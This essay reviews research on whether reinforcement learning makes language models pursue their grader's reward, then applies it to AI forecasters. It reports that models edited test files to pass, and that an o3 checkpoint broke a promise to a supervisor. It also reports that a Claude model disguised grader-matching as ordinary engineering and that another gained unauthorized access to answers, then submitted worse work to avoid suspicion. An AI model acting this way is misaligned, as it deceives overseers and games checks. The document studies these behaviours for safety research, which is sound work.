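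In this experiment, following the hint was itself useful to a model whose own arithmetic solved fewer than half the problems, because the hint was right half the time. The result therefore resembles a skill gap in *Physics of RL*, where a shortcut that works early can take over before the model learns the task. A model might learn to consult its grader for the same reason, but only where the grader revealed something the model couldn't easily work out for itself.

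A third experiment followed 15 internal features of another model during training on school mathematics problems. Features associated with correct answers at the start generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The step-to-step changes predicted with the Price equation had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. This close fit shows only that sampling can estimate the equation's terms well, because the equation is an identity and must hold for any update once the probabilities before and after are known. As Soubki and colleagues acknowledge, the equation accounts for changes that have already occurred and can't forecast the rest of a training run.

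*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. Most discussion of why traits spread has been qualitative, and they want measurements to give competing arguments common ground. Such measurements could help test the argument from variety, which depends on how well a real model's habits and skills transfer.

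### A system trained only to forecast

None of these works studies forecasters, so applying their variables to forecasting requires inference. For a system that learns only from past events, most of the variables would make score-seeking less likely.

The skill gap should be close to zero, because the best-scoring forecast of a past event is the honest one. Thinking about the grader helps only with the occasional ambiguous question or faulty record. Suppose this creates a gap of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the skills stayed fixed, raising score-seeking from 1% to 50% would take about 10,800 units of training under the single-task equation, compared with about 360 units for a gap of 0.3. But the skills would change during training, and a little progress at forecasting would erase such a small advantage.

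Forecasting skill also transfers well between subjects. Starting from base rates, discounting rumours and allowing for the time left before a deadline all help with questions about banks, elections and wars. Ten thousand questions on very different subjects may therefore reward much the same skills, usually under a single scoring rule. In the hundred-task example, by contrast, the skills specific to each task were useless on the others.

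The starting share of attempts that involve thinking about the score is effectively zero for a weather model trained from scratch, and the toy model can't increase a share of zero. A language model has already been trained on text about scoring rules, so some of its attempts may mention them from the beginning. If the more careful attempts happened to contain these mentions, training could make a remark about the Brier score more common even though it had no effect on the forecast.

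When a forecaster is trained on live outcomes, publishing 100% for the original bank instead of 60% improves its average score by 0.04. This gives score-seeking an advantage only if the forecaster finds the better answer by thinking about the score. A habit of exaggerating produces the same improvement and may be easier to learn.

### A general model that later makes forecasts

Many language models go through a lot of other reinforcement learning before anyone asks them for a forecast. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of such training, with more than 100 million attempts at tasks in areas including software engineering, mathematics, web search and office work. Fixing a program and searching the web probably have less in common than forecasts about two different banks. These tasks also leave more room to earn reward without doing the job, for example when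 a set of tests misses a bug. In this kind of training, a positive skill gap is plausible on many tasks at once, and Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function.

Broad reasoning skills transfer between these tasks too, so we can't tell from theory whether training will favour thinking about the score or skill at the task. Measurements also differ between models. Højmark and colleagues studied reward-seeking over a training run of OpenAI's o3, but vigji (2026) could not reproduce their effect in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

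Suppose a general model already has a strong habit of thinking about its grader when developers start training it to forecast past events. In the toy model, this training would do little to remove the habit, because the habit barely lowers the score. If half the model's attempts were score-seeking and they scored 0.01 worse than the others, 100 units of training with the skills held fixed would reduce their share only from 50% to about 44%. If they scored 0.3 worse, the share would fall to about 4%. A developer who looked only at the forecasting stage would find accurate answers and incentives that reward honesty, and could easily miss a habit the model had picked up while learning to write code.

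## Do language models trained by reinforcement follow their grader?

Ordinary training results can't show whether a model is trying to do its task or to get a high score from its grader. If the grader rewards programs that work, both aims lead the model to write programs that work, so further training penalizes neither.

Sometimes a model visibly follows a grader instead of the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may suspect that such a prompt is a test and do whatever it thinks the tester wants to see. To avoid this, Højmark and colleagues left the grader out of the prompt and used training to change what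 models believed about their graders.

### Planting opposite beliefs

The researchers use synthetic document finetuning. A language model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, set in a world where some claim is true. The researchers then train the model they are studying on these documents, much as it first learned from ordinary text. The documents describe what graders reward but never show an AI system acting on that information, so the model can't simply copy the behaviour.

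Most of the planted claims concerned programming style. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a loop or a compact expression called a comprehension. Neither is more correct, so a model has little reason to switch except to suit somebody's preference.

A model that learns that its grader rewards comprehensions may start writing them to please the grader, or because it infers that users like them too, so planting a belief about the grader alone isn't enough. Højmark and colleagues ran into this problem in early trials. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so they couldn't tell from the test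 whom the model was trying to please.

They therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Each authority gets about 4,600 documents, with the total length matched. If R₁ is the share of the first copy's programs that use comprehensions, and R₂ is the share of the second copy's, the log-odds gap is

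Δ = ln[R₁/(1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂/(1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model follows the grader more than it follows users. Subtracting one copy's result from the other's removes any general tendency to write comprehensions. Log-odds make habits of different strengths comparable, since a model that already writes comprehensions 95% of the time can't raise its rate by much. A gap of one unit corresponds to a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The researchers add one imaginary program of each kind to every count to keep the logarithms finite.

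They ran the same comparison with two other stylistic choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to think about it while programming.

### Checks on models with known aims

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version followed the authority it had learned to please. For instance, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader rewarded them and users preferred loops than when these preferences were reversed.

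The method did less well on three other sets of coding tasks, where the version trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader. The original model had leaned toward the grader on all four sets, and training moved it toward users on all four. So the method detected the direction of the change but misidentified the final aim, unless the training itself failed, which is Højmark and colleagues' explanation. Either way, a change in the gap from one version of a model to another is better evidence than the size of the gap in any one version.

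A second check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models, gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5, had learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in comprehensions across the three rival authorities rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already judged that the training affected gpt-oss-120b more strongly.

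The planted documents never mentioned test files or any other way of cheating. If gpt-oss-120b had learned only to edit test files, its grader's preference for one kind of list should not have affected its behavior, so the training seems to have taught it something broader about satisfying graders.

### The o3 training run

Højmark and colleagues then studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that aimed only to make the model more capable. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three stylistic choices, six pairs of authorities and two opposite sets of beliefs. They tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets combined a small programming task with a dilemma, such as whether to disable a monitoring system, but only the style of the code counted toward the gap.

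Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour against each of its three rivals grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the late checkpoint had not simply become more obedient to any authority it had read about.

The results vary a good deal around the average. The estimated probability that the gap had grown was at least 99% for every rival on two of the four original sets, but only 17% against users on a set of ethical dilemmas. On the ten added sets, it exceeded 95% in 20 of 30 comparisons. These probabilities account for the limited number of programs in each test, but not for the chance that another training run would have gone differently. An attempt to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 failed (see the previous section).

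Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, which matters more to most people than whether a program uses loops. In one task, a model needs a certain file-editing tool to finish its work, but a supervisor will grant it access only if it promises not to use that tool. The researchers taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse.

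| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the formula above to the rounded percentages. In the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second, and in the late checkpoint they were nearly 70 times as high.

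The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it had read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task barely changed its behaviour, even though the same documents described a leadership that demanded honesty. When it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, probably because both discuss honesty at length. A second task, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

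### Could better recall explain the trend?

A later checkpoint might follow the grader more just because it remembers the planted documents better. When Højmark and colleagues questioned the checkpoints directly, all of them recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly. But the late checkpoint was more likely to bring up the documents unprompted while it worked, which is some evidence for this explanation. On the ten added sets of tasks, the share of answers that mentioned the planted preferences rose from about 1% to 11% among the fifth with the longest reasoning.

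To rule this out, the researchers looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. However, this left very few answers to compare, since at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added sets qualified. They also found that the trend wasn't a side effect of longer reasoning or of measuring the gap in log-odds.

When the models did mention the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and almost never the rival's. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to care about graders, or programming may remind them of graders more than of company leaders or European law. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the second explanation by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't done so. The honesty results are harder to explain this way, because whether to keep a promise isn't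 a programming question.

Højmark and colleagues got a different result when they ran the experiment without retraining, stating the opposing preferences in the prompt instead. Both the early and the late checkpoint again favoured the grader, but the late one did not favour it more strongly, and in several conditions it favoured it less. They attribute this to the method, because the late checkpoint reasons more about whether it is being tested and is generally worse at following instructions. Small changes to such prompts can also reverse the result. A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons, but when the researchers added a one-line label hinting at a hidden bug, it went against the grader by 9 and 5 points.

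This is a reasonable case for preferring the planted beliefs. But Højmark and colleagues expected reward-seeking to grow during training, and they favour document training over prompting partly because only document training shows this growth. They also report having to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results. The large gaps in the late checkpoint are therefore firmer evidence than the upward trend.

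### Reasoning about the grader

Models also write about their graders while they work. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen as their capabilities training went on. This happened in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker compared the early and late checkpoints of the same o3 run and found that signs of awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

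A model that thinks about its grader might still do the task as intended. A sceptical essay, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the period they studied and that reasoning about oversight isn't harmful in itself. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to provoke reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints discussed their grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42%. Neither rate clearly increased from the early checkpoint to the late one, but the late checkpoint searched more often for files containing the grading program.

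Written reasoning can also leave out a good deal. Anthropic looked for awareness of graders inside a version of its model Claude Mythos 5 and published the results in June 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its safety and abilities. The researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. They sampled 50 points in the model's output from each programming episode and had another model judge whether the descriptions mentioned a grader. Because such descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked them against a simpler measurement, which compares the model's internal activity with the activity produced by sentences about being graded. The two methods broadly agreed.

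Most of the awareness they found was passive, only a background belief that someone would grade the work. In some episodes, though, the model seemed to choose its actions to satisfy the grader, almost always without writing about it. This happened almost exclusively in environments that Anthropic had classed as high risk for "grader hacking", in which a model exploits the model grading it. In those environments, both kinds of awareness increased over training.

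In another example, Claude Mythos 5 found the finished solution to a programming task in the project's history and copied from it. In its visible reasoning, it justified the choice as ordinary engineering, but the description of its internal activity at that point mentioned needing to make the choice look like good engineering and not like matching the grader.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affects behaviour. The researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being graded and had the model do similar tasks. The model became less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it was following instructions, and its reward fell. Suppression mostly changed how the model presented its work. The solutions seemed to change little, though the researchers didn't measure this.

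This is good evidence that awareness of a grader can cause behaviour that the grader rewards, and it comes from another company's model and a quite different method. It doesn't show that the model would set aside its developers' wishes to please a grader, as o3's late checkpoint did. Awareness was also low when Anthropic's staff used the model for real work. The results may not hold for the released model, which differed from the version the researchers studied.

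### Tampering with the reward

An older experiment may seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattery to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. Turner cites this experiment to argue that the cheating seen so far is nearly all specification gaming.

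Denison and colleagues found that milder cheating could lead a model to alter its own reward, though very rarely. Højmark and colleagues studied a different behavior, whether models would change their answers to suit the grading process. o3's late checkpoint could follow its grader closely and still leave the reward code untouched. The low rate of tampering in 2024 is therefore not evidence against reward-seeking, and the results for o3 don't show that tampering has become common.

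Some behaviour falls between the two. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's testing in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### How far the results reach

The o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, so their behaviour doesn't show how the o3 that OpenAI released behaves. Safety training might remove the tendency to follow the grader, or it might only teach a model that graders reward honesty, and most tests would give the same result either way. The tasks were also mostly short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues chose them because they expected reward-seeking to be strongest in code, where developers use a lot of reinforcement learning, so it may be weaker in other kinds of work.

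Models don't always learn the beliefs that researchers try to plant in them. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership recalled what European law preferred only 27% of the time. When the researchers trained it only on the documents about European law, it recalled the preference every time, so the other documents had interfered with its recall. In some of its wrong answers, the model remembered both preferences and then gave the one the leadership would like.

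Even a belief that a model can recite may have little effect on what it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The documents were meant to let the model learn to hack rewards without starting to misbehave in other ways, but they didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues used a slightly different training method, leaving out a marker at the start of each document and a share of ordinary text because these make planted beliefs less likely to come up. Still, a small gap in their test could mean that a model doesn't follow its grader, or only that it never really acquired the belief.

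The test also can't distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. Both motives produce the same gap as long as the model thinks a grader is watching. They would lead to different behaviour once the model believed that nobody was grading it or that its grades no longer mattered.

### When the grader is an event

None of these experiments involved forecasting, where answers are usually graded by applying a fixed scoring rule to the actual outcome. If nobody acts on a forecast of whether a bank will fail, the honest probability also has the best expected score. A coding model can persuade a careless grader with confident remarks about its own work, but a forecaster that gives only a probability can't add such remarks, and they wouldn't affect whether the bank fails. Anthropic found that models tailored their answers to the grader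 almost exclusively where they could exploit another model's judgement, so training on recorded outcomes should encourage this less than training on code does, though nobody has measured this.

A forecaster could still inherit the habit from a general model that learned it while writing code. It could also pick up the habit if its developers used a language model as a judge, either to rate its explanations or to settle ambiguous questions.

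The method of planting opposite beliefs could be adapted to test for this. One copy of a forecaster would learn that its grader deducts the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, while its clients want honest probabilities. This is not a proper scoring rule, because for an event with a 70% chance, an honest forecast scores −0.42 on average and a forecast of 100% scores −0.30. The other copy would learn that its grader uses the Brier score, while its clients want bold forecasts of 0 or 100%. For the same event, a forecaster that followed its grader would answer 100% in the first case and 70% in the second, and one that followed its clients would do the opposite.

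The rates of promise-breaking don't carry over to forecasting. Breaking the promise let o3 finish its task, but under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gains nothing by misreporting unless its forecast affects what happens. Even then, a forecaster that follows its grader would first have to work out that its forecast changes the bank's chances and that the change would improve its score. None of these experiments tested whether a model would do that.

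## What have language models trained to forecast learned?

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on forecasting questions and rewarded them for probabilities that matched what happened. The models became more accurate and better calibrated. They also developed some odd behaviors. Most of these lowered their scores, which is hard to explain if the models were trying to maximize their scores.

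### How developers train forecasters

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model wrote out its reasoning and then a probability. Its reward was the Brier score, or −1 if the answer contained no usable probability. A policy-gradient method then made answers that earned higher rewards more likely. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

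Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, because it tended to memorize outcomes on a second pass. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven answers to each. They compared its forecasts with those of the untrained model and OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, and with Polymarket's prices.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | −0.215 | 0.089 |
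| Model after training | −0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | −0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | −0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities a forecaster gives and how often the events happen, so lower is better. The trained model beat o1 on both measures but did much worse than the market.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to write about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles. The questions, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, have no fixed list of answers. The forecaster names an answer and gives the probability that it is right. After training, their 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score on 302 test questions than gpt-oss-120b, which is about fifteen times its size.

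In both projects the model worked from text that the researchers had already gathered. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, let the model do its own research. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, and trained it on 1,028 past Polymarket events. The model forecast each event from several dates, and on each date it could search only the news published by then. Training raised the share of questions on which its top choice was right from 41.6% to 50.5% on one benchmark and from 51.3% to 57.9% on another. Its Brier score rose from −0.731 to −0.626 on the first and from −0.612 to −0.528 on the second. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every option, so it can fall as low as −2.)

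*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on events that haven't happened yet. Each evening a program collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 or 85°F. The model must search the web at least once before answering. The program stores the answers, looks up the outcomes the following evening, computes the Brier rewards and updates the model. It discarded about 36% of the questions because it couldn't find their outcomes in time. Over eight days, three small open-weight models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration.

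### Where the gains come from

A forecaster that does its own research can improve by finding better evidence or by estimating probabilities better from the evidence it has. To separate the two, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that GLM-4.5-Air found before and after training, and had several models forecast from each set without searching. The articles found after training improved every model's Brier score, by 0.011 to 0.016. The models included some from OpenAI and Anthropic, so these articles were more useful in general, not just to GLM-4.5-Air. But when the original and trained versions of GLM-4.5-Air forecast from the same articles, the trained version scored about 0.06 better, so most of the improvement came from estimating probabilities better.

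The trained version was still 0.035 better when neither version saw any articles. So more than half of the gain in reporting came from better use of what the model already knew, or from more sensible default probabilities. It's hard to say how much of this involves base rates, because the model was instructed to start with one.

Some of what these models learn carries over to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained only on forecasting also became better calibrated on tests of factual knowledge and science. Its long-range forecasts became 44% more consistent, as measured by how much a trader could gain by exploiting contradictions between them. This suggests that training for accuracy can make forecasts more consistent, although Paleka and colleagues had found that forcing a model's forecasts to be consistent did not improve their accuracy.

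One would expect these results if training strengthened forecasting skills, and much the same results if it produced a score-seeker, since a score-seeker also needs those skills. The cases where training went wrong are more informative.

### When "Unknown" is a safe answer

Chandak and colleagues first rewarded their model with a version of the Brier score adapted to open-ended questions. An answer given with confidence q scores 2q − q² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. Trained on this reward alone, the model answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of samples. When they added a bonus of 1 for each correct answer, the figure dropped to about 4%.

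If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

2cq − q² = c² − (q − c)²

The expected score is highest at q = c, so the rule rewards an honest statement of confidence. But that maximum is only c², which is tiny on hard questions. If the model's best guess has a 5% chance of being right, its expected score is at most 0.0025.

| Answer | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward | Average with the bonus |
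|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown", 0% confidence | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best guess, 5% confidence | 0.0975 | −0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0525 |
| Best guess, 15% confidence | 0.2775 | −0.0225 | −0.0075 | 0.0425 |

Answering "Unknown" never loses points, and it scores higher than the honest guess 19 times out of 20. On average it scores only 0.0025 lower. Mild overconfidence lowers the average score by more than that, because any guess loses points on average once the stated confidence, q, is more than twice the true chance of being right. The bonus makes the honest guess worth 21 times as much on average, and even the overconfident guess then beats "Unknown". The bonus gives the model no reason to exaggerate its confidence, because its size does not depend on q.

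A score maximizer that knew its guess had a 5% chance of being right would guess, because its expected score would be 0.0025 rather than zero. By that standard, the model that answered "Unknown" fell slightly short of maximizing its score. But a model that can't tell a 5% chance from a 15% chance may do better by not guessing. The finding is therefore consistent with either a habit that the reward strengthened or a model that had worked out that guessing was risky.

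Chandak and colleagues changed the reward and retrained the model, which should make "Unknown" rarer under either explanation. To tell the explanations apart, a tester would have to keep the reward the same and change what the model believes about it. For example, the tester could make the model that answers "Unknown" believe that its grader now gives a bonus for correct answers and that its users would rather it didn't guess. A score-seeker should then start guessing, while a model with a fixed habit should keep answering "Unknown". As in the experiments on o3, a second copy would need the opposite beliefs.

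### Drift toward 0% and 100%

Turtel and colleagues had a different problem. Their first training method, a widely used one called GRPO, led the model to make many extreme forecasts. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the training program subtracts the average reward for that question from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Trained this way, the model put 39.3% of its forecasts at 10% or below or at 90% or above, and many were exactly 0 or 100%. In one case it described the chance that President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event as "almost zero", and then answered 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

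To see why the division matters, suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the model's answers are 90% and half are 100%. If the event happens, 100% scores 0.01 better than 90%. If it doesn't, 100% scores 0.19 worse. On average, 100% scores 0.01 worse, so the Brier score favours the honest forecast of 90%. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two gaps the same size. Since 100% scores better nine times as often as it scores worse, training then favours it.

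Ye and colleagues proved a more general result that covers questions with several options, assuming the model answers each question many times. With the division, training pulls the forecast toward a distorted probability that depends on how much the scores vary under each outcome. For a yes-or-no question where the model's forecasts are close together, their formula multiplies the true odds by the model's current odds. An event with a 90% chance has odds of 9 to 1. If the model already forecasts 90%, training pulls it toward 81 to 1, or about 98.8%, and this target moves closer to 100% as the forecast rises. With more than two options, the distortion can also spread the forecast more evenly across them.

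In their experiments, the division made both the Brier score and the logarithmic score worse, whichever they used as the reward. It barely changed how often the model's top choice was right. It mainly harmed calibration, by making the model too confident.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* suggested instead that such extreme forecasts are probably a sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. That may be true of a model that has memorized its training questions. But Turtel and colleagues removed most of the extreme forecasts by changing one step in how the update is calculated, so poor reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

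This is fairly good evidence against the idea that a model trained on a score must come to pursue it. The reward was a proper score throughout, and a model that understood the Brier score and aimed for a good one would not answer 0% for an event it considered unlikely but possible. The model instead learned the behavior that the update rule strengthened, even where that behavior lowered its score. Turner's account of reward predicts this. The result does not rule out score-seeking in a model that is better at working out what its grader rewards.

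*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) trained models on resolved questions and let them look up old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models failed in the opposite way, by settling on 50% for every question, which scores −0.25 whatever happens. Like "Unknown", this answer carries no risk, but it can lower the score much more. If 35% of the questions resolved as yes, a model could average about −0.23 by answering 35% every time.

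Levy thinks single outcomes are too noisy to learn from efficiently on this scale. In a separate simulation, Levy trained a small model on school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75. A model rewarded for coming close to the right number got about 75% right. Another version treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a single random draw of either 0 or 100. Models trained on those draws got about 65% right, no better than a model rewarded only for the format of its answers. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that these experiments had used the division by the standard deviation, which weakens the results from training on outcomes.

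### Reasoning that fits a known outcome

Policy-gradient training reinforces the whole answer, including the written reasoning. Suppose a model is asked twice whether a bank will fail. One answer relies on a baseless rumour and says 95%, and the other weighs the evidence carefully and says 60%. If the bank fails, the first scores −0.0025 and the second −0.16, so training reinforces the reasoning based on the rumour. Such luck should even out over many questions, but a model may see few questions of any one kind.

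The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang et al., 2026) warns that rewarding a model against a single outcome can teach it to write reasoning that justifies the outcome instead of following the evidence available at the time. It cites Singh and colleagues, who found it safer to reward a model against how often similar cases turned out a given way. The danger is probably greatest when the model already knows what happened, either because the event was in its original training text or because it has seen the question before. It then has little reason to search or weigh evidence, and a plausible argument for the right answer gets the same reward as careful reasoning.

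The model may produce such reasoning because it recalls the outcome and writes the kind of explanation that usually comes before a forecast. This is a simpler explanation than an attempt to fool the grader, because the Brier reward depends only on the probability, and making a false argument persuasive would not raise it. (Turtel and colleagues did add small penalties for gibberish and missing explanations.)

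Xu and colleagues describe research that estimated open-weight models' forecasts from their internal activity and found that many were largely settled before the model wrote any reasoning. An early forecast may still be honest, for instance if the model quickly recognizes a familiar kind of event. But the written reasoning is a poor guide to a forecaster's motives, and if it never mentions the score, that is only weak evidence that the score played no part.

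A model's mention of its score is also weak evidence that it is seeking that score, because it may just be repeating its prompt. The instructions for AlphaBet state that a proper scoring rule will be used to grade the model, and that both overconfidence and needless hedging will worsen its score. A tester could replace this statement with a description of a different rule and see whether the forecasts change. A change could mean that the model is seeking its score or only that it is following instructions, so planted beliefs would again be more informative.

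### Leaked answers, market prices and other shortcuts

Training can also strengthen ways of scoring well that have little to do with forecasting. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write questions from news articles and told it not to reveal the answers, but more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on questions without removing these leaks made the forecaster worse, and they suggest that it may have learned to take shortcuts. Looking for the answer in the question would earn high rewards in training but wouldn't help with questions that don't contain it.

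Turtel and colleagues used another model to flag headlines that revealed too much, but they describe this check only for the test questions. Some training questions may therefore have come with headlines from after the chosen date, and the model could have learned to rely on them.

Copying market prices is another possible shortcut. On the questions Turtel and colleagues used, Polymarket's prices scored 0.039 better than the trained model, so a model would have done better by finding and copying them than by making its own forecasts. The models in FutureWorld can visit betting sites during training. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this access may give the models a large advantage, and leave its effect on what they learn to future work. Some of the models' improvement could come from getting better at finding the odds.

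Copying can't explain everything Turtel and colleagues found. They simulated betting one share on each test question, for or against the market price, and the trained model made $52 on bets costing $433. Nearly all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. The model's bets on those questions won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied, so it had some information or judgement that the prices didn't reflect. When the market was confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

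In Levy's most successful experiments, the reward depended on how closely the forecast matched the current Polymarket price, and a small model came closer to the prices than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training on prices avoids the noise of single outcomes, but it teaches the model to predict the market price rather than the outcome. The price itself, or a figure close to it, had leaked into 8 of the 1,024 news summaries Levy used, too few to account for the result.

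Levy's models also relied too heavily on their summaries. One summary wrongly suggested that strikes between Israel and Iran had already settled a question about their ceasefire, and the trained model gave a probability of 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Models of three sizes performed about equally well after training, which Levy takes as a sign that the summaries limited their performance.

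Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with the method of Chandak and colleagues, which gives the model a few fixed passages and no way to search. When they later let the model search, it used its research tools 8.3 times per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on the main benchmark was also worse than the untrained model's, although part of the difference may come from how they converted its single confidence figure into probabilities for every option. The trained model seems to have kept a habit from training, where it could not search, even though a model aiming for a high score would have had good reason to use the tools more.

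### Has any forecaster tried to influence an event?

A forecaster can learn to influence events only if its forecasts sometimes change the outcomes used to score them. This was unlikely in all of these training set-ups.

| System | What grades the forecast | Could the forecast change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Outcomes of past Polymarket questions | No |
| Chandak and colleagues | Answers taken from past news articles | No |
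| AlphaBet | Outcomes of past Polymarket events | No |
| Levy | Past outcomes, or recorded market prices | No |
| FutureWorld | Outcomes on the following day | Only if someone acted on it |

Ye and colleagues prove that the reward favours honest forecasts, explicitly assuming that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecaster. That assumption is true of recorded events. Turtel and colleagues simulated their bets after the fact, so the bets couldn't move a price.

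FutureWorld comes closest to giving a forecaster influence over events, because the model answers before they are decided. But the training program stores each forecast until the outcome is known, and Han and colleagues describe no step in which anyone reads or acts on it. Many of the questions concern things that no forecast could affect, such as tomorrow's temperature.

Xu and colleagues conclude that existing evaluations don't yet establish that published forecasts change outcomes. Some evaluations only replay historical markets, and results from at least one planned live test were still pending. The evidence therefore includes no clear case of a model choosing a forecast for its effect on an event. This is only weak reassurance, because tests of models that never had any influence can't show how those models would use it.

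Publishing FutureWorld's forecasts would not necessarily change what its training rewards. The model answers each question four times, and training scores all four answers against the same outcome. If the question were about the bank and depositors read an answer of 100%, the bank would become more likely to fail, but the other answers would share the benefit. Training would still favour 60% over 100%, as it does when developers publish one forecast and reinforce another. Dividing by the standard deviation would still push the model toward 100%, but it would do so even if nobody read the forecasts. Training would reward influence only if each answer had its own readers and its own outcome.

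## What would a forecaster trained on past events do once its forecasts affect events?

Suppose developers train a forecaster on thousands of banks whose fate they already know, and then publish its forecast for a new one. Depositors read the forecast and react, so the new bank's chance of failure is again 30% plus half the forecast. The developers can't tell from the old banks what the forecaster will do here, because rules that give identical forecasts for all of those banks can give very different forecasts for the new one.

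### Four rules that fit the same record

| Rule | Forecast for the new bank | Chance of failure once published | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the expected score | 100% | 80% | −0.20 |
| Match the chance that results from publishing | 60% | 60% | −0.24 |
| Forecast as if nobody will read the answer | 30% | 45% | −0.27 |
| Say what a human forecaster would say | Depends on the human | – | – |

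A forecast of zero alarms nobody, so the table takes 30% as the chance of failure when depositors see no forecast at all. (Chan's drift model treats the same bank as having an original chance of 60%. On that reading, a forecaster that ignored its readers would also say 60%.)

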